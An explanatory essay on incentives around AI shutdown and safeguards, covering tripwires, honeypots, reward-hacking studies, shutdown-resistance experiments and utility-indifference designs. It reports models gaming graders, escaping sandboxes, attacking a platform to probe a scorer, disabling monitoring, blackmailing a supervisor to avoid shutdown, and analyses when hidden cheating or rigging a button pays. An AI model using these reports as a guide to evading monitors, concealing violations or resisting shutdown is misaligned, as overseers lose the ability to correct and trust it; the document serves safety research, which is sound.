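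Even if shutdown is the agent's best option once the tripwire fires, the agent may have reason to set the tripwire off or to avoid doing so. Suppose ordinary work gives a total reward of 10, and after the tripwire fires, shutdown gives 20 and everything else gives 0. The agent then does best by misbehaving to set off the tripwire. If shutdown gives only 5, the agent still shuts down once the tripwire has fired, but it has reason to avoid detection. The 2015 model has the same problem with its button.

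The tripwire makes the problem worse in one respect. In the 2015 model, people may press the button for many reasons, so the agent might get them to press it with a harmless trick. A tripwire that responds only to confirmed misbehaviour is harder to fool. That is usually an advantage, but if the agent wants the tripwire to fire, it leaves real misbehaviour as the only way to get the reward.

The agent doesn't have to foresee any of this. If the tripwire fires during training, the learning process strengthens whatever behaviour came before the large reward, including the misbehaviour. The Road Runner agents learned to get themselves killed in much the same way. Adding rewards for progress towards shutdown could cause a different failure, described by Marklund and colleagues, in which the agent stays on to keep collecting them. An agent already known to have gone wrong would then keep running.

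### Honeypots

Safeguards that gather evidence can also become unreliable when a system wants to trigger them. One example is a honeypot, which is a planted opportunity to misbehave. It might be a file of passwords that the system has no reason to open. Opening the file does no damage but alerts the people watching, who conclude that the system would probably steal real passwords too.

An AI system that opens a honeypot, such as a decoy password file, may want the passwords, or it may want to be caught because it expects to gain something from the response. The alert is the same in both cases, so it is good evidence that the system wanted the passwords only if the system expects to gain nothing from being caught.

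A system that wants to be caught opens the planted file in a honeypot because it recognizes the trap, but it may leave real passwords alone because stealing them unnoticed would bring no response. Researchers who took the test result at face value would probably reject a system that was no threat to the passwords. They might also explain away a real theft as another attempt to get attention. Researchers more often worry that a system will recognize a honeypot and behave well until nobody is watching.

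A system might also misbehave to get a response other than shutdown, such as a person's help with a task it is stuck on, a restart that clears its earlier mistakes, or extra time while someone investigates. Researchers could look for this kind of motive by running the same test with different consequences. If a system misbehaves more often when it expects to be shut down for it than when it expects nothing to happen, some of its misbehaviour is aimed at the shutdown. This comparison only works if the system believes what the researchers tell it about the consequences, and a system that has seen many tests may not.

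### What an alarm can still tell people

For an alarm, we can calculate how much information people lose. Suppose it goes off in 90% of dangerous cases and 2% of safe ones, and 1% of all cases are dangerous. Out of 10,000 cases, 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones set it off. When people hear the alarm, the chance of real danger is 90 out of 288, or about 31%, which is high enough to be well worth investigating.

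Now suppose the agent benefits from the alarm and sets it off in half of the remaining safe cases. This adds 4,851 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means danger falls to 90 out of 5,139, or less than 2%, barely above the 1% people would have assumed without an alarm. If the agent also sets it off in half of the dangerous cases that the alarm would have missed, the chance is still under 2%.

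An agent that did this far less often would still make the alarm much less reliable. If it set off the alarm in only 2% of the remaining safe cases, the chance that an alarm indicated real danger would fall from 31% to 19%. Safe cases are so much more common than dangerous ones that false alarms in even a small share of them add up.

People would notice that they were answering 18 times as many alarms, and would probably start to ignore some of them or make the alarm less sensitive. If either change means that people stop coming for minor problems, an agent that wants them to come has a reason to cause something they can't ignore. People also can't count on the agent to help fix the alarm. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, but an agent that benefits from an oversensitive alarm has a reason not to report it.

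When an agent with an ordinary task has reason to trigger a safeguard for the help it brings, a simple remedy is to let the agent ask for that help directly. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned that the fire alarm brings staff, who then clear the aisle it needs to use. If the robot can call the staff directly, and they come just as quickly, it has no reason to set off the alarm. The direct call has to work about as well as the alarm, so a company that lets such requests wait for hours will keep getting false alarms.

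The same remedy wouldn't work for an agent whose only goal is shutdown, because the agent would use a direct call to shut itself down before doing any work. For such an agent, an alarm is informative only if setting it off requires the ability that people are worried about, as with the button in the locked safe.

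## What reward hacking shows about graders, monitors and off-switches

The robot that sets off a fire alarm is hypothetical, but researchers have observed many trained systems exploiting the mechanisms meant to check them. Most of this evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward or score in a way its designers did not intend. The evidence covers graders (which score a system's work), monitors (which look for rule-breaking) and off-switches. In each case, it matters what the system stood to gain and whether it triggered the safeguard, avoided it, disabled it or manipulated it with misleading evidence.

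### How a score becomes a target

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high reward and less likely if it earns a low one. The reward comes from a grader, which may be a set of software tests or another AI model. When the grader is a set of tests, code that works only on those tests gets the same score as a correct program, so training strengthens whatever produced it just as much.

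Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that after training, an AI system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever training rewarded, even though it no longer receives rewards.

A system can hack its reward without any notion of a grader, for example if it has merely picked up a habit of skipping difficult tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of text suggested that a grader would reward even numbers.

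To measure a model's tendency to follow graders' preferences over its developer's, researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's set, graders rewarded a certain style of code and the developer preferred the opposite style. In the second copy's set, these preferences were reversed. If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The conflict between grader and developer matters because a model that learned only that graders liked a style might conclude that users liked it too.

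Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it could complete its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

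To check their method, they measured a model that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the main result with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. So training on a score can make a model attend to its grader, but doesn't always.

### A model trained where cheating paid

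In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when cheating is often rewarded. They trained a large Anthropic model in 80 environments that they knew it could hack, taken from Anthropic's real training. They meant the experiment to approximate a training run in which the company had made little effort to prevent hacking.

The model learned to game its graders, and its misbehaviour spread well beyond the original tasks. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized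 attack, so the hackable environments are a likely cause.

The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. When there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would have scored well, the model appeared aligned, so Qi and colleagues found the problem very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests.

They found no evidence of self-preservation, or of any interest in rewards beyond the current episode. This fits the model's incentives. If a system aims only for a high score on its current task, being switched off can interfere with that aim only until the score is final. Such a system might strongly resist shutdown in the last five minutes of a task and not resist at all once the task has been scored.

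### An attack to learn how a scorer worked

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through a particular weakness and submit a string of data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They could already produce the strings without doing their tasks. But they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the strings and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that the main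 motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

The check didn't exist, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed. Their belief in a safeguard kept them from cheating in the simplest way but led them to do something far more harmful. The prospect of oversight changed their behaviour, but much of the change was an effort to conceal, as Gans and Holden observe in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026).

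Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments meant to get information for the others. This is the closest that agents in the incident came to triggering a safeguard on purpose. An agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by finding out what the scorer rejects, and hundreds of others may benefit from what it learns.

METR bases its conclusion about motive mainly on messages between the agents and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. The investigators had to use other AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these as often unreliable. Still, the conclusion explains why the agents under investigation kept going after they had the strings, whereas a wish to steal answers does not explain it.

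According to *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents doing routine engineering work had switched off safety monitoring or its alerts, but had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

### When breaking a rule pays

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that attacks like the one on Hugging Face are a consequence of training that focuses on reward. The analysis covers an agent that earns a reward for accomplishing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it violating a safety rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule pays when

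*G* > *d* × *P*,

where *G* is the extra reward the agent can expect from the violation, *d* is the chance that the monitor detects it, and *P* is the penalty.

Suppose the mission is worth 10 and the penalty for breaking the rules is 20. An agent succeeds 40% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them. If the monitor detects 30% of violations, the expected penalty is 6. Following the rules then yields 4 on average, while breaking them yields 9 minus 6, or 3, so the agent does better to follow them.

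If further training makes the agent better at evading the monitor and the chance of detection falls to 10%, the expected penalty falls to 2 and breaking the rules yields 7. To deter the agent again, designers would have to raise the penalty above 50, or above 500 if detection fell to 1%. Deterrence is harder still when the mission is impossible, because following the rules then yields nothing and breaking them yields 9 before any penalty. With a penalty of 20, the monitor would have to detect more than 45% of violations to deter the agent.

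The agent doesn't need to calculate any of this. If runs with a violation earn more on average than runs without one, training reinforces the violation. Baum argues that the agent can come to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around, when it should treat them as evidence of what people want. Separate training in good behaviour may not be enough, because an agent that can tell this training apart from its ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during that training. More training can therefore make the agent less safe. Baum thinks that better monitors help but leave developers in a contest with the agent that they might have to win every time.

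Gans and Holden are more hopeful about penalties. In the economics of enforcement, inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough. This works only up to a point for people, who have limited wealth and can refuse a bad bargain, but a developer can set an AI agent's training penalties as high as it likes. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents cannot learn in advance which runs people will audit. If an agent can erase the evidence, *d* may fall to zero, and then no penalty is large enough to deter it.

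The two analyses differ mainly over whether people can keep *d* from falling as agents improve. A record that the agent can't alter would help, although someone would still have to recognize the violation in it. Very large, rare penalties also have a practical drawback, because if only one violation in a thousand brings a penalty, a training run may contain hundreds of rewarded violations before the first punished one.

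Baum makes a similar argument about the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Even if the reward depends only on the result, training also strengthens the reasoning that led to it. If a model persuades itself that a rule doesn't apply, then breaks the rule and earns a reward, it becomes more likely to reason that way again.

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) provides some evidence that training can lead models to rationalise conclusions they already favour. An AI judge compared models' reasoning with the written principles they were supposed to follow and scored how much they rationalised. Rationalisation increased during training on every task. But the trend can apparently be reversed. When Anthropic assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, which it tentatively attributes to changes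 in their training. It also reported that its tests before release had not warned of misalignment as severe as these incidents showed.

### How a penalty can favour hidden cheating

A penalty can also change how a system cheats. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, compares obvious and concealed cheating when detection means losing the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 and cheating takes effort worth 0.05. Concealing it takes another 0.1 but lowers the chance of detection from 80% to 20%. On a task that the system can't solve honestly, the results are:

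| What the developer does | Obvious cheating | Hidden cheating | Admitting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Withholds the reward if it detects cheating | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Makes cheating earn nothing, detected or not | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Withholds the reward, and pays 0.7 for admitting failure | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

Without a penalty, hiding the cheating is wasted effort. The penalty in the second row makes hidden cheating the best choice, so the monitor would report fewer cases even though the system still cheats every time. In general, hiding is worthwhile when the system loses less by it than it would from the penalty.

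Giving no reward for cheating removes the incentive completely, but it requires a grader that the system can't fool. The approach in the last row instead rewards the system for admitting failure. Gans and Holden also recommend giving a system credit for stopping when it can erase the evidence of what it did. In OpenAI's evaluation, agents with impossible tasks would have had less reason to study the scorer if they had earned some credit for an honest report.

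This reward for setting off a safeguard can also encourage false reports. On a task that the system can solve, honest work earns 1 minus the effort it takes. If that effort exceeds 0.3, the system does better to say that the task is impossible and collect 0.7. The developer then has to check these reports, which may require knowing whether the task has a solution.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that confines what a model learns from hacks detected during training to a separate set of parameters, which the developers remove afterward. In tests with small models and simple monitors, this could prevent even hacks that the monitors couldn't detect. The method also avoids giving the model a reason to hide its hacks, because the model loses no reward when a hack is detected.

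*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured cheating across 44 versions of AI models, with 60 trials of each. The models wrote code in situations where a test conflicted with their instructions. They cheated in 64.4% of trials overall, 64.7% without pressure and 61.4% under a threat of shutdown. A model that cared much about staying on should have cheated more or less under the threat, depending on which it thought would keep it running, so the small difference suggests that shutdown mattered little to the models.

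Cheating rates varied widely between versions. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80% of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 96.7%. Claude Opus 5, released in July, cheated in 1.7%, and the three Claude versions from September and October never did. These three also told the user about the conflicting test in more than 90% of trials. They would be unlikely to do this if they had only learned to hide their cheating, a possibility that Hochberg's model raises.

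Ambiguity may explain much of the cheating in such tests. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a related experiment in which five of seven models cheated in 88% of trials. When the researchers added one sentence saying which instruction took priority, no model cheated in 280 trials. In 279 of them, the model left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict. Before the sentence was added, these models had apparently been choosing between two instructions and following the one that the tests measured.

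### Do models resist an off-switch?

Ambiguity is also at issue in the dispute over shutdown tests. In the experiment that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

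The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, had tried other clarifications in 2025. By Thorstad's account, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions explained that, to shut down, they only had to keep asking for the next problem. They also stopped resisting when told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to preserve itself would have had more reason to resist after hearing this, so the result suggests that the main cause was confusion about the task.

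Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers do something about it. The disputed step is from there to resistance when an AI system's actions are leading to a catastrophe. Thorstad gives four reasons for caution:

1. Nothing in the task would have caused significant harm if the model had continued.
2. The evidence comes from one study of one task.
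3. The difficulty lay largely with Grok 4, which researchers already thought unusually risky.
4. Clearer instructions removed the resistance.

These are good reasons not to predict catastrophic resistance from behaviour on maths problems, but they are less reassuring about the off-switch itself. Someone stopping a system in an emergency may not have time to find the wording that works. The models also had very little to gain by continuing. They had no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt their work, so disobeying would have seemed to have little downside.

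Thorstad also describes a test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It tried to avoid a safeguard by threatening the person who controlled it, and it stood to gain continued operation. But a story with such a convenient secret may prompt a model to play a villain, which is a common criticism of tests that resemble role-play.

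### Shutdown tests in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid both ambiguity and role-play. They gave ten models seven office and engineering tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In two tasks, the shortcut was to interfere with controls that would shut down a machine or a training run, although the model could ask for more time through an official tool.

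Each task came in eight versions that changed one feature at a time, such as whether the instructions mentioned monitoring, how much was at stake, or whether the rules allowed the shortcut. The researchers used the final state of the computer, not the model's stated reasoning, to determine whether it had taken the shortcut.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, and the other eight models took the shortcut in about 2% of their trials. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This matches the incentive analysis, because blocking the procedure makes the honest option worth less and so increases the gain from the shortcut. The agents given impossible tasks in OpenAI's evaluation were in the same position.

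*ShutdownMod* covers more kinds of work. The researchers inserted six kinds of stop request at ten points in each recorded run and tried them on seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. In the main experiment, a model could confirm that a request was genuine by checking a digital signature.

They also ran a smaller version with no way to check. Separately, they planted fake orders to stop in files that the models read while working. The right response to these is to ignore them. The results for a set of command-line tasks were:

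| Model | Didn't stop, signature available | Didn't stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

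Without the signature, most models were much less likely to stop. The three that most often ignored genuine requests stopped for few or none of the planted ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most obedient models, stopped for most of them. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion. If an agent obeyed every instruction to stop that it read, anyone who could edit a file could switch it off.

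Some models carried on even after confirming the signature, so suspicion doesn't fully explain the failures. In the main experiment, models were most likely to comply when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use their changes, which left little to achieve by continuing. For recorded sessions with developers, the failure rate was 0.3% after a cancellation and 2.7% after a plain request to stop. On one set of programming tasks, failures also rose from 0.3% to 1.2% toward the end, and some models wrote that they were nearly finished. On the command-line tasks, however, failures were least common near the end.

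In most failures on the programming and command-line tasks, the AI system just kept working. An operator who watched only for open refusals would have missed them.

### What carries over to agents that want to be shut down

None of these experiments gave a system the goal of being shut down. When systems interfered with a safeguard, they mostly did so to get a score or finish a task, and a response from the people in charge would have made that harder.

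The findings on graders are the most relevant to Goldstein and Robinson's plan to reward an agent for pressing a shutdown button, because the software that gives the reward has to detect the press and is therefore a grader. A model that had learned to pursue its score, like the one Qi and colleagues trained, might try to make that software record a shutdown that never happened. This failure would be harder to notice than an attachment to the button, because the training records would show the agent shutting down every time.

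One objection to training an agent to value shutdown is that it might do harm to get people to switch it off. Qi and colleagues' experiments make this more plausible, because they showed that training can produce a model that will carry out long, harmful plans for a score. But an agent trying to provoke a shutdown needs people to notice the harm, and their model had nothing to gain from that.

The incentive analysis suggests that better monitoring, which deters an agent that dislikes the response to detection, would encourage violations by an agent that wants it. In the earlier example, breaking the rules brought an expected 9 from the mission, less a 30% chance of a penalty of 20. If the agent instead values the response at 20, the violation is worth 9 + 0.3 × 20 = 15, compared with 4 for following the rules. The violation would be worth only 11 at 10% detection and 29 with a perfect monitor,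 so training would favour violations that the monitor catches.

Some of the evidence is mildly encouraging for shutdown-seeking designs. Qi and colleagues' model became dangerous without showing any sign of a survival goal, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda's models shut down readily once they understood the request. Training on rewards doesn't seem to give every model a survival goal that would compete with a goal of shutting down. A goal of finishing a task may compete more strongly.

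Researchers could test part of this with existing methods. Using Højmark and colleagues' technique, they could teach one copy of a model that graders reward being shut down and another copy that graders penalize it. They would then give both copies genuine stop requests, planted stop requests, and a rule whose violation leads to shutdown. If the first copy broke the rule more often and more openly, that result would be the first direct evidence that a trained model will misbehave to trigger its own off-switch.

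## Compensating the agent so that it is indifferent to shutdown

Utility indifference is a method for removing an agent's reasons to seek or avoid shutdown. Designers add a compensating term to the agent's utility function so that the agent values being shut down and staying on equally. The agent calculates how large the term has to be.

### Making the explosives irrelevant

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the method with a thought experiment about an AI whose motives people don't fully understand. Someone is ready to blow up the AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that planned to betray people would first take control of the explosives, or of the person guarding them. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful betrayal, taking control would only add steps that could go wrong. It would probably leave the explosives alone, and people could still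 stop it.

Setting the value of an explosion by hand would require knowing how much the AI valued betrayal, and designers who knew that would remove the motive instead. Armstrong's formula doesn't require this knowledge. The designers choose an event, X, that will set off the explosives, such as one result of a quantum measurement. Every future in which X occurs then gets a new utility,

*v* = *u* − U(X) + U(not X),

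where *u* is its old utility. U(X) is the average utility of all futures that share the same history up to the measurement and in which X occurs, and U(not X) is the average for those in which it doesn't. If the averages are 3 and 100, each future with an explosion gains 97, so both kinds of future are now worth 100 on average. Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions before the measurement are then the same whatever the probability of X.

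Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant. This also keeps U(not X) defined. If the AI worked out that X was certain to occur, U(not X) would be an average over impossible futures, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. A shutdown button is harder to handle because a capable agent can influence the people who press it.

### The correction term

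Soares and colleagues adapted the method to their three-step model of the shutdown button. The combined utility function is

U = U<sub>N</sub> if the button stays unpressed,

U = U<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*) if someone presses it,

where U<sub>N</sub> describes the task, U<sub>S</sub> rewards shutting down, and *a* is the agent's first action. The correction term is

*f*(*a*) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*].

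E stands for expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that".

The first part of the correction is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would have expected from its task if the button had stayed unpressed, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a press. The second part is a penalty equal to the utility the agent expects from U<sub>S</sub> after a press, so the agent gains nothing by causing one, however high a value the designers give shutdown.

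The earlier worked example included an agent that tried to get its button pressed because shutdown was worth 20. With the correction, the same agent leaves the button alone:

| First move | Chance of a press | Value if unpressed | Correction | Value if pressed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.2 | 10 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cause a press | 0.9 | 8 | 8 − 20 = −12 | 8 | 8 |
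| Prevent a press | 0 | 9 | not needed | not needed | 9 |

The last column would be the same whether shutdown were worth 0 or 1,000, so the designers no longer have to find the right value for shutdown.

After the button is pressed, the compensated agent acts just as an agent with U<sub>S</sub> alone would (Theorem 3). It has already taken its first action by then, so the correction adds the same amount to every remaining option and can't change their ranking. For example, if U<sub>S</sub> gives 20 for shutting down and 0 for refusing, a correction of −10 turns these into 10 and −10, and the agent still shuts down.

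Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Let *p* be the probability of a press after action *a*, and write N and S for the two expected values in the correction. The action is worth

(1 − *p*) × N + *p* × (S + N − S) = N.

Because the probability of a press no longer appears in the calculation, the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher N and won't give up any task value just to make a press more or less likely.

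An ordinary agent that cared only about the task and was sure that nobody would press the button would also maximize N. By Theorem 5, the compensated agent therefore chooses its first action as that ordinary agent would, and continues to do so as long as the button stays unpressed.

A compensated agent can correctly predict that the button will be pressed and still ignore this, which can be wasteful. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent running a car factory where people could press a button to stop the production of petrol cars. Without compensation, the agent diverted some production into lobbying people to press the button later. With a version of the compensation, it never lobbied, however effective Holtman made the lobbying. But in one run, it halted production just before the press to build a better production line for petrol cars, which it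 never used.

### Pressing the button to escape bad news

Soares and colleagues found a way for the agent to gain by interfering with its shutdown button, although these theorems seem to give it no reason to do so. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the coin, or it can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

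By Theorem 4, the agent compares what it would expect from each action if the button stayed unpressed. If it just watches, an unpressed button reveals nothing about the coin, so watching is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Given no press, heads is certain, so building the arm is worth

1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

If the agent builds the arm and the coin lands heads, the agent gets 10 from its task. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down. The penalty then cancels what the agent gets from U<sub>S</sub>, and the bonus gives it 10, which is what it would have expected without a press. The coin still lands tails half the time, but with the arm the agent gets 10 either way.

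Under Theorem 4, the agent will not give up task value just to make a press more or less likely. But it would give up almost 5 units for the arm, because the arm confines the press to cases in which the task has gone badly.

The same reasoning leads to reckless gambles. Suppose a reliable plan is worth 9, while a risky one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 0. An agent that can arrange for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever the risky plan fails values that plan at 10, so it chooses it over the reliable one. It will almost always be shut down having achieved nothing.

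An agent that can't reach its shutdown button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its task goes badly, so that people will press the button. An agent that wants to be shut down poses the same danger, but here the designers were trying to make the agent indifferent.

The agent also has the opposite incentive, to prevent a press that would follow good news. If an arm already presses the button on heads, an unpressed button means tails, and the agent expects 0. Removing the arm raises its expected value to 5. Similarly, if the people in charge would shut the agent down after a sudden success, it has a reason to manipulate them into leaving it on, even though shutting it down may be a sensible precaution when they don't trust its goals.

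Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a similar failure in an agent that gives the two utility functions fixed weights, such as 75% for doing the task if the button isn't pressed and 25% for shutting down if it is. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent arranges to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The futures without a press then contain no impact, so the agent behaves as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%.

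Using the real probability of a press as the weight doesn't help, because the agent's plans change that probability. If the agent assumes that a press is 10% likely, its best plan is to press if there is an impact, which makes a press 99% likely. At 99%, its best plan is to press if there is a miss, which makes a press 1% likely. Its best plan is then to press if there is an impact again, so it never settles on a plan.

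Holtman's correction avoids the coin problem by calculating the bonus from the situation at the time of the press. After tails, the agent can expect nothing more from its task, so its bonus is 0 and the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. Holtman also simulated a gamble that would either double car production for one step or reduce it to zero, with an arm that pressed the button after a loss. An agent using the 2015 formula always took the gamble, even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent refused when the chance of winning was 40% or less, was indifferent at 50% and accepted at 60% or more.

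When the agent accepted the gamble, it still built the arm, because in this simulation the arm came with the gamble and used no extra resources. If the agent could have gambled without building the arm, and building it had used up resources, it would have had no reason to build it.

### Machines that ignore the button

An agent that acts as if nobody will press the shutdown button also has no reason to prepare for shutdown. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could write software that safely halts the machines when someone presses the button, but this might take slightly more work.

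Suppose the extra work of making the software safe reduces the task's value from 10 to 9.99. If someone presses the button, U<sub>S</sub> is 0 when the machines stop safely and −1,000,000 when they keep running. With software that ignores the button, the correction after a press is 10 − (−1,000,000), which cancels the penalty and leaves the agent with 10. With safe software, the agent gets 9.99, so it writes the dangerous software to gain 0.01.

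Theorem 6 states this generally. The agent prefers an action that is even slightly better for the task, no matter how much worse it is for shutdown. The agent might even remove its own shutdown code for the same reason. The theorem follows from Theorem 4, because safe machines do not affect what the agent expects if nobody presses the button.

Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign in front of U<sub>S</sub>. Anything that makes shutdown go worse also reduces the penalty by the same amount. Soares and colleagues point out that two of their requirements conflict here, because an agent that pursues its task exactly as U<sub>N</sub> describes until someone presses the button can't also spend effort on keeping its machines obedient unless U<sub>N</sub> rewards that.

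Holtman attributes part of the problem to the model's assumption that nothing in the world can change the utility function. In Holtman's own model, the function is stored in the agent's computer, where the agent or someone else could alter it. The agent then has a reason to protect the function, including the part that applies after the shutdown button is pressed, as long as a press is possible.

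But Holtman's agent still wouldn't give up a single car to protect equipment that it would need only after the button was pressed. It was also indifferent between building a second production line that could be stopped and one that couldn't. Holtman fixed both faults by adding a large penalty, applied before the button is pressed, for any situation in which the agent couldn't do well after a press. This penalty covers only what the shutdown function measures. In the simulation, that function counted finished petrol cars, so the agent could still build an unstoppable line that made petrol engines.

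Holtman's correction subtracts the value that a hypothetical agent with only the shutdown function could expect, so the real agent can also gain by lowering that value. In one simulation, the real agent could build a device that would sabotage electric car production if it detected exactly the shutdown function in the agent's computer. The real agent had the combined function, so the device would never go off. But the device lowered the hypothetical agent's expected value, and with it the penalty, so the real agent gained if the button was pressed. It built the device and lobbied people to press the button sooner. Holtman later changed the calculation so that the device no longer affected the penalty.

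### Events that an agent can rig

The arm and the sabotage device are both ways of profiting from an event that the agent can influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, make this idea exact. An event X is unriggable if, after any history *h*, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows:

P(X | *h*, π) = P(X | *h*, π′) for all policies π and π′.

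An event is riggable if its probability depends on the agent's policy. The pressing of a shutdown button is usually riggable, unlike the quantum measurement in Armstrong's thought experiment.

The main example is a robot at a concert. It first works at the door, giving wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later at the bar, where it should serve only people with wristbands. Half the visitors are old enough, and judging by appearance is right two-thirds of the time. The robot can check a visitor's ID, but loses 1 point for doing so. A person checks 1% of the visitors whose ID the robot hasn't checked and corrects any mistake, for which the robot loses 1 point. At the bar, the robot gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without.

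Each set of rewards works well alone. With only the door rewards, the robot judges visitors by appearance, because checking ID would lower its expected reward more than the small risk of a fine does. With only the bar rewards, it serves exactly the visitors who have wristbands. With both, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. This earns an average of 0.99 per visitor, because the person at the door catches only one visitor in 200. Judging by appearance would earn 149/300, or about 0.50, because only half of the visitors would get wristbands.

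One remedy, the policy counterfactual, replaces the riggable event with whether that event *would* have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. The robot's default could be to check everyone's ID. Under that policy, all adults and no minors would have wristbands, and the robot can't change anyone's age. If the bar reward depends on this hypothetical wristband, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. It still judges by appearance, so about a third of the people it serves are underage, compared with half before.

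This method requires a suitable default policy and a model of the world good enough to work out what would have happened under that policy. The robot never has to follow the default, which would be a poor policy because of all the ID checks. But the method works badly for an emergency button, because the agent's reward depends on a hypothetical press, not a real one. If the default were to do nothing, and people pressed the button because the agent had done something alarming, the agent would have no reason to obey.

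The causal counterfactual lets a real event control the agent. It uses two unriggable events as stand-ins, one for X and one for its absence, and must meet three conditions:

1. Each stand-in is never more probable than the event it represents, whatever the agent does.
2. Each stand-in is statistically independent of the reward attached to it.
3. The agent can never be sure that neither stand-in has occurred.

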